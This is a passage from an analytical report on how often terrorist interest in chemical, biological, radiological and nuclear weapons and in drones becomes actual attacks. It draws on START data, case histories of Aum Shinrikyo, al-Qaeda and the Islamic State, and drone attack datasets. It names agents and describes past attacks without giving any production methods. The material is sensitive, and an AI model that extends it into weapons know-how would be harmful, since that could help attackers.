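In 2017, an Islamic State controller in Syria directed a cell in Sydney that dropped a plan for a chemical attack and tried instead to hide a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, the cell's members went back to the chemical plan, and the authorities stopped them. A count that covers only CBRN events or only bombs can miss part of what the cell did.

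Substitution also means that a failed conversion is not always good news. A group becomes more dangerous if it gives up on a chemical weapon it could never have made and builds a bomb instead. Binder raises the possibility, in a footnote, that a government might sometimes do better not to push plotters away from CBRN weapons, if the police are more likely to detect such plots or the plotters are less likely to carry them out.

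### Counting perpetrators instead of events

Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014), in *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, counted each group, cell or lone actor once, however many attacks it had made. They included criminals, who were the largest category by motive. Of 373 perpetrators, 158 were unidentified. The researchers excluded these and doubtful cases, then recorded the furthest stage that each of the remaining 163 had reached.

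| Furthest stage reached | All (163) | Chemical (126) | Biological (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot, proto-plot or attempted acquisition | 20 (12%) | 11 (9%) | 8 (18%) |
| Possession of an agent or weapon, including threats | 39 (24%) | 22 (17%) | 23 (52%) |
| Attempted use | 7 (4%) | 6 (5%) | 2 (5%) |
| Use with measurable consequences | 97 (60%) | 87 (69%) | 11 (25%) |

In this table, as in the event counts, people who pursued biological agents were much less likely to use them. About half stopped at possession.

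The overall 60% surprised the researchers, who warned of the same bias towards cases that ended in use. They also considered whether crude attacks were inflating the figure, but found that use still accounted for 46% of POICN's "heightened interest" events. This check is weak because an event can qualify by causing at least five casualties, which only an attack can do, so the subset is itself biased towards use.

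Of the 63 perpetrators whose involvement with chemical or biological agents had clear start and end dates, more than half were involved for less than a year, and over three-quarters for two years or less. Such short periods leave little time for the trial and error through which the IRA improved its mortars.

### Which groups pursue these weapons

Event databases can't show why most armed groups never pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because the groups that never tried aren't in them. Several studies have dealt with this by matching the events START recorded to a list of armed groups compiled for other purposes.

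*Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) found that terrorist organisations were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons if they had alliances or were based in authoritarian countries with relatively strong links to the wider world. It found no significant relationship between religious ideology and the pursuit of these weapons. The result for alliances agrees with Horowitz's finding on suicide bombing.

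The 2014 study by Ackerman, Bale and colleagues used data on terrorist organisations from 1998 to 2007. Of 59 cases in which an organisation had made at least a minimal but sustained effort to get or use a chemical weapon, 15 (25%) involved use or attempted use. This is about half the rate for chemical events in START's database. One likely reason is that the study's data have one entry per organisation per year, which keeps the busiest groups from dominating. The data included only one use or attempted use of a biological agent, too few to analyse.

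Alliances and rivalries with other groups were both associated with chemical weapons use, but a group's size, age, state sponsorship and control of territory were not. Use in one year did not predict use in the next, so chemical weapons did not seem to be becoming routine for the groups that had tried them.

These findings are not very secure, because the main model has 15 explanatory variables and only 15 cases of use or attempted use. A few different events could change which factors appear to matter. The model's estimated chance of chemical use is 27% for an Islamist and ethnonationalist group with four rivals, 15 allies and 100 killings. The average group had about one ally and one rival, so groups like this are very rare in the data.

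Campbell and Murdie (2023) argue in *Keep the Informants Talking* that widespread repression makes CBRN terrorism more likely because people who know about a plot stop telling the authorities. Their statistical results support limiting repression to reduce the risk. In *Breaking taboos*, Asal and colleagues compared 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 and found that those that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. They interpret this as a sign that some groups are willing to break taboos to shock people. Attacks on cultural sites are easier to observe than a group's intentions, so they could serve as a warning sign, but CBRN weapons are so rarely used that most groups that attack such sites would probably never use them. In the Global Terrorism Database, a much broader record that START also maintains, only 433 of 181,691 attacks between 1970 and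 2017 used CBRN agents, or about one in 420.

An average across such different cases can hide opposite effects. Breiger and colleagues analysed 175 high-credibility events from 1998 to 2011 and found that, overall, religious extremists were less likely than others to have obtained an agent. In a cluster of events in South Asia, they were more likely to have done so. A typical event in that cluster was an acid attack in November 2008 on girls walking to school near Kandahar, Afghanistan, which blinded two of them. Breiger and colleagues suggest that weak policing there at the time gave the attackers more freedom.

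CBRN events range from spraying acid from a water pistol to trying to buy spent nuclear fuel, so a conversion rate for the whole category mostly reflects how many of the easier kind there were.

### A model of the stages

Clark and Guarrieri took the probability of each step in their simulated plots from the 517-event edition. To simulate one type of perpetrator, such as a cult, they gave extra weight to events involving that type. They found links between the type of perpetrator, the choice of weapon and the outcome.

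The model shows where plots tend to end, unlike a single conversion rate. Gaps in its data carry over into its results, and the 2021 paper warns against applying its findings to anyone who is not already pursuing a CBRN weapon. The model can't estimate what share of people with a passing interest will start pursuing one.

The model also treats a plotter who failed to produce a working weapon as having abandoned the plot. This simplifies the simulation but merges people who changed their minds with people who hit a technical barrier. The difference matters for forecasts that involve better tools, because technical help could let people who hit a barrier succeed but would do much less for people who changed their minds.

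START's data on individuals can't fill this gap either. Education level is unknown for 393 of the 541 people, and prior experience with the materials is often missing too. Newspapers rely heavily on officials for such details, and officials often have little interest in providing them. Binder recommends more in-depth studies of individual plots and suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about what terrorists can do than successful attacks.

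## Case histories of weapons programmes: Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Researchers have studied few weapons programmes as closely as Binder recommends, and they know Aum Shinrikyo's best. This section compares it with al-Qaeda's attempt to obtain anthrax before 2001 and the Islamic State's chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017. All three groups wanted both chemical and biological weapons. Aum and the Islamic State certainly injured people with chemical agents, but none of the three is known to have injured anyone in a biological attack.

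### Aum Shinrikyo from 1984 to 1995

Most of what outsiders know about the inside of Aum's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. A second edition followed in 2012, in English and in Japanese (*オウム真理教*).

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara, opened the yoga school that became Aum in 1984. The cult had about 1,300 members in 1987 and 4,000 at the end of 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 in Japan, and ABC News (2025), in *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, reports a peak of 30,000 more in Russia and elsewhere. The cult raised money from donations, yoga classes and health food businesses, and full-time members gave up everything they owned. Bleek estimates that it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.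 For comparison, it spent about $7 million on the February 1990 parliamentary election, in which Asahara received 1,783 votes and none of its candidates won a seat.

By then the cult's leaders had already committed murder. In 1989 they killed a member who wanted to leave, and that November they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. While planning the Sakamoto murder, Asahara asked what the most powerful poison was, and a follower answered that it was botulinum toxin. The cult had none, so the killers used other means. After the election defeat, Asahara preached that people outside the cult were not worth saving and ordered his followers to obtain the toxin.

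The people Shoko Asahara chose were educated, but not always in the right subject. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained in veterinary medicine and virology. Hideo Murai was a physicist, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a newly qualified doctor. Masami Tsuchiya, who joined full time in 1991, had a master's degree in chemistry. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves.

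In 1990 Aum members drove trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin. Their targets included two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the authorities noticed nothing. Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, had warned of a coming catastrophe and summoned followers to a seminar on a distant island. About 1,000 people came, and many joined full time.

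That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud over a land purchase, not knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The arrests led the cult's leaders to expect a raid, so they dismantled both the chemical and the biological facilities.

The cult resumed its biological work in 1992, this time with anthrax. In 1993 members sprayed a liquid from the roof of a cult building in a residential neighbourhood, and later from a truck. Some birds and pets may have died, but again no people did. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, which nobody tested until after the Tokyo subway attack two years later. The cult also tried botulinum toxin again in 1993, against individuals and a subway station, with no effect.

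Asahara's interest in nuclear weapons did not progress nearly as far. The cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium, but no bomb programme followed. Bleek also describes a visit by members to Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia, where they hoped to learn about machines that cause earthquakes. A list of every weapon Aum showed interest in would be long, and most of the entries would be fantasy.

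The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. On 20 March 1995 they released it in five carriages on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour. Police raided the cult's headquarters two days later, and Asahara's arrest that year ended the weapons work.

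### Settling the casualty figures

Death tolls for the Tokyo attack range from 12 to 14. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* (2020), by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives 13. A fourteenth victim died in 2020 after 25 years of severe after-effects, and Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) gives 14, so that is the best current total. The agency's figure of more than 5,800 injured counts people who received payments under a compensation law, so it leaves out anyone who never claimed. Press reports usually give more than 6,000.

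In Matsumoto, eight people died and about 140 were injured, according to trial records. The two sarin attacks together killed 22 people, about four-fifths of the 27 deaths that ABC News attributes to the cult but only about 4% of the deaths in START's 35-year count of attacks with chemical and other unconventional agents. Aum is important in the literature more for what it made and how many people it injured than for how many it killed.

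### How Danzig's team got its evidence

Japanese prosecutors built their cases around the sarin attacks, which had victims, and paid far less attention to the biological programme. To learn more about it, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began interviewing cult members in a Tokyo detention centre around 2008. A larger team returned in 2010 for longer interviews and also corresponded with former leaders. Some of the people it questioned had been sentenced to death.

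The prison interviews lasted at most an hour, and at first only 30 minutes, and the prison did not allow recordings. Much of the conversation mixed Japanese and English, and only two members of the team spoke Japanese. Endo, who knew most about the biological work, did not take part, partly because he was unwilling and partly because of Japanese rules on condemned prisoners. The account of why the biological work failed therefore rests on the memories of his colleagues, some of whom had limited knowledge of it. Danzig and colleagues believe that many of their witnesses were honest, but admit that some of what they heard was mistaken.

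In the first edition, published in 2011, the team thought that the cult had produced a little sarin with techniques meant for mass production. After more interviews, it concluded in the second edition that all the sarin came from laboratory work and that the purpose-built factory never produced any. Nakagawa told the team that the cult would have reached mass production within a few more years. That may be true, but nobody can check it, and he was a doctor recalling a project he saw only in part.

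The team also kept some details vague and left out an appendix on how the cult made sarin, to avoid teaching terrorists anything.

Bleek worked on the early stages of the project, so his article is not independent confirmation. Milton Leitenberg, an American arms control scholar, gives a more independent account. In *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, Leitenberg (2018) recalls publishing an explanation of the anthrax failure in 1999, based on information from the chief toxicologist of the Tokyo region, and says that two later Japanese books supported it. He and Danzig's team agree on the main point, that the cult's anthrax was a harmless strain. They differ on why the botulinum toxin failed. Leitenberg says the cult never had the right organism, while Danzig's team lists several possible causes without choosing between them. Japan executed Asahara and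 12 of his followers in 2018, so new testimony is unlikely to settle the question.

### Why the chemists got further

Danzig's team concludes that chemical weapons are probably more accessible than biological ones to groups that want to kill large numbers of people. At the study's launch, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that biology required "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a suitably trained chemist could follow written instructions. This is the tacit knowledge argument again, but with a higher barrier for biological weapons than for chemical ones, a contrast Bleek also draws.

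Part of the difference may come from whom the cult happened to recruit, however, since Aum had a trained chemist working on chemistry but a virologist working on bacteria. Even in the chemical programme, the factory never worked, accidents were frequent, and the cult had trouble spreading its agents effectively. According to Leitenberg, it made the sarin for the subway attack in haste.

The cult's organisation also contributed to its failure. The leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which helped keep it secret but limited it to the skills of a few people. They also preferred to work within the cult even when outside help would have been quicker. Asahara could provide money and labour at will, but he put favourites in charge who were badly placed to judge the work and who exaggerated their progress to please him. Nakagawa tested the supposed botulinum toxin on mice and saw no sign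 of poisoning. Some of the mice died anyway, which left him unsure, and nobody in the cult had the job of saying that the project had failed.

Fear of exposure slowed both programmes. Danzig's team calls the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", and the columnist David Ignatius, quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), points out that Japan had no law against making poison gas. Yet the 1990 arrests, which had nothing to do with weapons, were enough to make the cult dismantle its facilities. Modest enforcement can evidently do a lot of damage to a secret programme even when the police don't know it exists.

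### Comfort or warning

Bleek finds the story both reassuring and worrying. It is reassuring that a rich, determined group with trained scientists, its own buildings and about five years of little police interference still harmed nobody with a biological agent. He thinks the failure was "over determined". The lack of a harmful agent was probably enough to explain it, but if the cult had overcome that, other obstacles would probably have defeated it too. Most groups interested in biological weapons have less money, fewer scientists and more attention from the police.

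Asahara came to a similar view, deciding that American talk of bioterrorism was a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

The worrying interpretation of the case starts from Aum's persistence through early failures and accidents. Danzig's team argues that analysts should treat a group's failures with these weapons as a warning that it may succeed if it continues. On this view, Aum's mistakes were also particular to it, and a group that did not answer to a guru or believe in earthquake machines might make fewer. Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, because most cults with bizarre ideas are harmless but occasionally one is not.

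The two readings are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Persistence brought Aum success in chemistry. In biology, the cult tried again three years after its first attempt, using the original agent and a new one, and apparently stopped at the same point. Nothing in the record suggests that its biologists were improving. The failed releases of 1990 and 1993 were good evidence that Aum was dangerous, and a police force should act on such evidence. But they were poor evidence that the cult was getting closer to a biological weapon, which a forecaster should take into account when estimating how often biological programmes succeed.

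Whether the mistakes were peculiar to Aum is a question that only other groups can answer.

### Al-Qaeda's anthrax effort

Al-Qaeda did no better than Aum Shinrikyo, although its leaders were not subject to a guru's whims. Leitenberg, working from declassified documents, describes "a mildly serious effort" to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan that was badly carried out and produced no results. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second in command, ran it. Al-Qaeda paid a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate to obtain what it needed, but he failed. It gave the laboratory work to a Malaysian member with a bachelor's degree from an American college, whose experience was in routine medical testing. He achieved nothing, and the group never had a strain capable of causing disease. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists also offered advice, none of which seems to have helped.

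Al-Qaeda's effort did not get past the attempt to acquire weapons. The American-led invasion that began in October 2001 then drove the group out of its Afghan bases, so nobody knows how far a longer effort would have got. Because it was cut short, this case should carry less weight than Aum's effort, which lasted five years.

Still, al-Qaeda's programme shared two of Aum's faults. The person doing the work was trusted but unqualified, and the group never obtained a harmful agent. Danzig's team had predicted that other groups would face the same trade-off between secrecy and skill, because a secret organisation has to pick its scientists from the few people it trusts. But al-Qaeda hired the microbiologist from outside its ranks, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

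Leitenberg is a long-standing critic of official warnings about bioterrorism and tends to use dismissive language, but his facts about al-Qaeda are specific enough to be useful. He is also right that images can mislead. Footage of al-Qaeda killing caged animals with cyanide appeared in hundreds of articles and official studies, although killing a dog in a cage is little evidence of an ability to attack people.

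The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in the autumn of 2001 are an exception to this record of failure. American investigators blamed a scientist at the government's main biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If they were right, one highly trained insider did what Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda could not. That would fit the view that skill and access to an agent matter more than money or numbers. It would also mean that a base rate drawn only from organised groups leaves out the only biological attack of the period that killed people with a living organism.

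### The road to Mosul

The Islamic State's chemical weapons came after more than a decade of attempts by related groups in Iraq. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017) traces the interest back to 1999 and Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the Jordanian militant who later led al-Qaeda in Iraq. American forces captured one of his facilities in northern Iraq in 2003. In April 2004 Jordan announced that it had stopped his network from attacking its intelligence headquarters with truck bombs and a toxic cloud. Leitenberg obtained the list of chemicals on the trucks from Jordanian agencies, and found a very large amount of explosives and a very small amount of pesticide. A dataset coder who relied on the announcement would record what was essentially a large conventional bomb as a major chemical plot.

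Another Iraqi insurgent network, al-Abud, sought chemical expertise in late 2003. It recruited two chemists in succession and asked them for a nerve agent and for sulfur mustard, a blistering agent used in the First World War. Neither chemist produced either agent. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team searching for Saddam Hussein's weapons, had dismantled the network by June 2004.

Al-Qaeda in Iraq then tried a simpler method, adding chlorine to about 20 vehicle bombs between October 2006 and June 2007. One such attack in March 2007 exposed as many as 300 civilians, according to Binder, Quigley and Tinsley's *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (2018). Strack finds that the chlorine made the bombs no deadlier than explosives alone. Some of these attacks count as operational use if the test is whether victims were reported harmed, but they gained the attackers almost nothing over an ordinary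 car bomb except fear. Leitenberg dates the start of the chlorine bombings two years earlier and attributes them to al-Abud. Such disagreements can change which group is credited with a success or failure in any count.

The campaign ended in 2007. Strack points to the arrest of a leader, while Binder, Quigley and Tinsley suggest that supplies ran out or that the American troop surge made it harder for the group to operate. No further reports of Sunni jihadists using chemicals appeared until 2013, when Iraqi forces arrested a cell of five men with three makeshift laboratories.

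### What the Islamic State did with a city

In June 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and a university there. UNITAD's *ISIL (Da’esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a summary by the United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes, describes how the group took over the university's laboratories, equipment and stores and put scientists to work. They developed at least eight toxic substances and tested some of them on prisoners. The Arms Control Association reported in 2021 that prisoners died in these experiments.

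Strack divides the Islamic State's chemical attacks into phases. For the first year the group used captured industrial chemicals, mostly in roadside and vehicle bombs. From July 2015 it also fired sulfur mustard in mortar shells and rockets, which made it the first non-state group to combine a banned chemical warfare agent with projectiles. Laboratory analysis of samples from one attack showed that the group had made the agent itself rather than taking it from Saddam Hussein's old stockpiles. Attacks peaked in April 2016, with eight that month.

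The Islamic State had resources on a scale that Aum never had. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* (2023) reports a monthly budget of over $1 million for the committee that made the group's weapons and ammunition of all kinds. More than 1,000 fighters worked in production, hundreds of them in the chemical programme, and the group advertised for scientists abroad. Leitenberg, writing before these findings, thought that a single French national was probably responsible for the mustard agent. Both accounts could be true, since a large staff can depend on one person who knows the chemistry. Strack sees no evidence that the group ever made a nerve agent and describes its expertise as fairly low.

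Counts of the Islamic State's chemical attacks vary by a factor of two or more. Strack counts 76 across Iraq and Syria, drawn from local news and social media, many of them not independently verified. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley discarded weak reports and arrived at possibly 37. UNITAD's investigators covered only Iraq and found at least 13, with unconfirmed reports of 35 more. Leitenberg suspects the counts are inflated, partly because the Islamic State had an interest in exaggerating. But Binder, Quigley and Tinsley read more than 80 issues of the group's own publications and found no mention of chemicals in the issues that appeared within about a week of 16 chemical incidents.

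In 2018, analysts took the Islamic State's silence about the programme in its propaganda as a sign that the group's leaders may not have fully supported it. Records that UNITAD collected later indicate that Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the group's leader, authorised the attacks, approved bonus payments for soldiers who carried them out, and personally ordered the one on Taza Khurmatu, a town south of Kirkuk. The analysts' inference was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong, which is a reason to be careful with similar inferences about groups whose files nobody has captured.

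The group fired 42 projectiles at Taza Khurmatu on 8 March 2016, at least 27 of them containing sulfur mustard. Two children died and thousands of people sought treatment. The OPCW, which oversees the international ban on chemical weapons, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to blame the group for a mustard attack on the Syrian town of Marea on 1 September 2015 (OPCW 2024). The Independent reported that eleven people had symptoms. An earlier mustard attack on Marea killed a child. The Islamic State's dozens of mustard attacks caused at least three confirmed deaths, whereas Aum killed 14 people in a single morning on the subway.

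### How much territory explains

Strack attributes the programme to the group's access to safe territory, laboratory equipment and a supply of chemicals, after years in which related groups had the intention but not the means. The comparison with al-Abud supports this explanation. Both groups wanted sulfur mustard and operated in Iraq, but al-Abud was a hunted network that lasted months, while the Islamic State was a kind of government. The programme's end also supports it, since Strack found no recorded chemical attack in the three months or so after the group lost Mosul, even while it was fighting for its other strongholds.

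Holding territory also exposed the Islamic State's chemical weapons programme to airstrikes. American special forces captured a leading figure in the programme in February 2016, and his interrogation led to airstrikes on people and sites connected with it. Hiding the work became harder while its military value stayed low, and by early 2017 small drones could harass enemy troops more cheaply. The programme was therefore already shrinking when the loss of Mosul ended it.

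Binder, Quigley and Tinsley note that most insurgents who have controlled territory never used chemical weapons. They think that Iraq's own history with such weapons, and the Syrian government's use of them from 2012, shaped the Islamic State's choice to use them. Chapman (2017), in *Islamic State and Al-Nusra*, compared the group with al-Nusra, a rival jihadist force in Syria. He concluded that both could carry out basic chemical attacks and had the same religious and retaliatory justifications for them, but used chemical weapons differently. Groups with the same means and apparently similar motives can therefore differ in how often their interest becomes use.

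Although the Islamic State had captured a university, UNITAD had found no evidence of biological agents in any of the group's attacks when it reported in 2023. The group's eight substances included ricin and botulinum toxin, and members looked into anthrax. Nobody has shown how hard the group tried, so the lack of a known biological attack is weaker evidence than Aum's repeated failures.

The Islamic State's chemical skills did not spread far beyond the battlefield. START's researchers surveyed 77 international terrorist incidents linked to the group between May 2014 and January 2017 and found no public report of a chemical bomb among its devices. The clearest exception was the chemical plan that the Sydney cell abandoned and then revived in 2017, though Australian police judged that the cell was a long way from a working device. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley concluded that the battlefield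 programme predicts little about chemical terrorism elsewhere.

### From a few cases to a rate

| Effort | Furthest stage reached | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological | Attempted use in 1990 and 1993, nobody harmed | The cult turned to chemistry |
| Aum, nuclear | Early attempt to acquire | No bomb programme followed |
| Aum, sarin | Use that achieved its purpose, 1994 and 1995 | Police raids and arrests |
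| Al-Qaeda, anthrax | Attempt to acquire | The invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 |
| Islamic State, biological | Possession of toxins, no known attack | The loss of Mosul |
| Islamic State, chemical | Use that achieved its purpose, close to routine in 2016 | Airstrikes and the loss of Mosul |

Two of these six efforts achieved their purpose, and none of the three biological ones did. Neither fraction is a good estimate of how often terrorist interest becomes operational use, because these groups are famous for having tried unusually hard.

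Even if the groups were typical, three cases would be too few to make the biological figure reliable. If every such group had a 63% chance of success, there would still be a 5% chance that all three would fail. Three failures are therefore enough to rule out the idea that biological attacks are easy for a well-funded group, but not to distinguish a 1% chance of success from a 30% one.

These cases do support a limited argument about weaker groups. If organisations with millions of dollars, dedicated staff and years of work failed at a task, a typical cell with none of these will probably fail too. The argument holds only if the large groups had more of whatever the task required. The 2001 anthrax letters are a reason for caution, because one insider's training mattered more than Aum's whole budget.

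Even without a full list of interested groups, it is possible to estimate how often one succeeds over time. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley describe the Islamic State as only the second non-state actor, after Aum, to make chemical warfare agents in any useful quantity. Leitenberg puts about 22 years between the two. That is roughly one group every couple of decades, but the estimate rests on two events and does not account for how many others tried. By 2014, Ackerman and colleagues had identified 126 chemical perpetrators, and Aum was still the only one to have reached this level of ability. This suggests a rate below 1%, although most of the 126 did use some cruder chemical.

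Case histories can also correct the databases, as Leitenberg's list of the chemicals on the trucks in Jordan does, but mostly in hindsight. Danzig's team warns that its account still has gaps after years of work, and that an analyst watching Aum at the time, with only partial information, would probably have been misled. The police had samples of the cult's anthrax in 1993 but did not identify them.

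A single vivid case can also have more influence than it deserves. In *Globally Aum*, Reader (2012) argues that Aum, although one of Japan's smaller and less successful new religions, has had a greater global impact than any other Japanese religious movement, largely through its effect on security policy. For people who worry about terrorists with unconventional weapons, the subway attack became the standard example of what a private group can do. It is a good example, but no other group of its kind got so far, and most of Aum's weapons projects failed.

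## Field records of drone use by armed groups

Drones are the clearest case of armed groups turning interest in a technology into regular use, but the process took more than twenty years. Aum Shinrikyo bought remote-controlled helicopters around 1993, hoping to release sarin from them, but switched to trucks after the helicopters crashed. In October 2016 the Islamic State became the first terrorist group known to have killed with a drone, when one of its drones exploded and killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By the following spring it was carrying out from 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month.

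Armed groups were interested in drones before Aum. *Off the Shelf* (Chávez and Swed, 2020) reports that in 1973 the Jewish Defense League, a militant American group, discussed bombing the Soviet mission to the United Nations with a drone aircraft. Counting from then, the wait was 43 years. Both figures mostly reflect how long manufacturers took to sell cheap, capable drones to the public, which Chávez and Swed date to about 2013 in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*.

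### Plots before 2016

Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center collected the early cases in *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (2016). He counted four groups with lasting drone programmes and 13 one-off cases involving other groups and individuals. On seven occasions, a group or individual had a drone and apparently meant to arm it. Aum Shinrikyo chose another method, and the authorities stopped the other six.

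In 2002, Colombian soldiers raided a camp of the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla army, and found nine model aircraft that the rebels allegedly planned to fill with explosives. In 2011, the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, an American who had studied physics and wanted to fly model aircraft carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. His supposed al-Qaeda contacts were undercover agents. Ferdaus was serious about the plan, though an official of the Academy of Model Aeronautics called the idea "kind of a joke, actually", and a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

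Other cases are much weaker. In 2012, Spanish police arrested three men over an alleged plot against a Gibraltar shopping centre, and the interior minister described one of them as a very important al-Qaeda operative. All three were free by the following April, without a trial. Rassler found that journalists were quick to exaggerate such stories. He also thought a 2008 case in Egypt only loosely qualified as a credible plot.

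By October 2016, groups in three of Rassler's 17 cases (18%) had successfully used armed drones. They were Hezbollah, the Islamic State and Jabhat Fateh al-Sham (formerly al-Nusra). Excluding the Gibraltar and Egyptian cases raises the rate only to 20%. Hamas had flown what appeared to be an armed drone but had not hurt anyone with it. It has since done so, which raises the total to four of 17 (24%).

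All four groups with programmes eventually used armed drones successfully, while none of the 13 one-off cases had done so when Rassler wrote, a difference that the average obscures. Part of this difference comes from his definitions, since he reserved the word "programme" for groups that flew drones often or had built something lasting. Even so, it is a reason not to apply one conversion rate to both an insurgent army and an individual with a model aeroplane.

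Groups also differed in how long they took. The dates below come from Rassler, from *On the Horizon* (Veilleux-Lepage and Rassler, 2025) and from *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024), a study of armed drone attacks.

| Group | First recorded interest | First flight on an operation | First armed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | 1993 | None | None |
| Hezbollah | 1997 | 2004 | 2006, when Israel shot the drones down |
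| Hamas | 2003 | 2014 | Disputed in 2014, certain by October 2023 |
| Islamic State | 2013 | 2014 | 2016, after a reported attempt in December 2015 |

Hezbollah took nine years to go from interest in drones to an armed flight, and the Islamic State took about three. Hezbollah's first success came later, in 2014 according to Haugstvedt and in 2016 according to Rassler.

In 2016 Rassler concluded that many terrorists had shown interest in drone technology but "few have successfully deployed it in any meaningful way". He also warned that a wave of attacks might follow. His conclusion was a fair summary of the record, but as a forecast it would have been badly wrong within six months. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Reaping the Whirlwind*, drone use spread faster and more widely than many, though not all, drone experts had expected.

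### The Islamic State's paperwork

The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* describes 21 internal records of the group's drone programme that Iraqi forces recovered in Mosul. They include mission forms that fighters filled in during 2015, which had a tick box for bombing alongside those for other kinds of flight. The group was therefore planning armed flights at least a year before its first known killing by drone, when an outside observer would have recorded only surveillance and filming.

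Purchasing records show how the Islamic State got its drones. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) uses court files on a network run by two Bangladeshi brothers, along with the work of Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons. Together, these sources point to purchases involving at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. The nine drones that investigators recovered and traced came from sellers not named in the court files, so the group probably had several supply networks. In December 2015 an American strike killed one of the brothers, and police in three countries arrested people linked to the network, but the bombing campaign did not peak until more than a year later.

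The Islamic State's drone programme was cheap by the group's standards. The median price in a 2016 survey of 202 commercial drones was $600. If the group had lost a $600 drone in each of 100 attacks a month, replacing them would have cost $60,000, a small part of the monthly arms budget of over $1 million that UN investigators later found.

Its effects are harder to measure. Military officials believed that the drone bombs killed more than a dozen people, and Rassler puts the number of injured in the dozens. The injury figure is probably too low, since a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was treating at least ten drone victims a day. The death toll also understates what the group gained. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, recalled a day when 70 drones were in the air, the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped, and the only available response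 was small-arms fire.

The advantage didn't last. Observers reported only seven Islamic State drone sightings in September 2017, after the group had lost Mosul.

### Datasets of armed attacks

Haugstvedt and Jacobsen (2020), in *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies*, compiled 440 cases from open sources and databases. They found that armed groups mostly attacked hard targets, such as military bases, and had not caused mass casualties. Haugstvedt's later update covers 1,122 attacks from 2006 to 2023. The Houthi movement in Yemen carried out 431 of them and the Islamic State 257, together 61% of the total. Groups with ties to Iran, including the Houthis, carried out 53.9%.

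About half of the attacks (50.8%) reached their target. Defenders intercepted 37.3%, and the outcome of the rest is unknown. An attack could reach its target without hurting anyone, and the dataset contains no plots that ended before a launch. The 50.8% therefore measures only how often launched attacks reached their target, and can't be compared with the 48% of recorded CBRN events that became attacks.

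Interception was much rarer in the 2020 data, at 21%. If Haugstvedt left the coding of those 440 cases unchanged, defenders must have stopped nearly half of the attacks added to the data since. That would fit the last phase of the adoption curve, in which defenders catch up, but some of the change comes from the Houthis firing at Saudi Arabia, Israel and warships in the Red Sea, all of which have strong air defences.

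In the roughly 600 incidents for which Haugstvedt had figures, the attacks killed 494 people and injured 868. At least 200 of the deaths came from two attacks, on a Yemeni military camp in 2020 and a Syrian military college in 2023, in which the attackers also used missiles. Even including those two attacks, the total is slightly lower than the 546 deaths that START attributes to CBRN agents over a longer period. Armed groups came to use drones routinely, but at least up to 2023 the attacks were not very deadly.

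After its selective video of January 2017, the Islamic State went on to carry out drone attacks almost daily and publish footage of them, according to MEMRI's *A Decade of Jihadi Organizations' Use of Drones*. Armies announce the drones they shoot down, so the record includes failures that defenders saw but is missing many that nobody saw. If there were one unseen failure for each recorded attack, the share of attacks that reached a target would fall from 51% to 25%.

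The datasets also miss real attacks. Mexican officials report far more drone attacks by cartels than the 22 Haugstvedt could verify. If the Islamic State carried out even 60 attacks a month from March to June 2017, it made about 240 in those four months, nearly as many as Haugstvedt records for the group's whole history. Both errors are probably large, and they bias the success rate in opposite directions if the missing attacks were hits.

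### Which groups adopt drones

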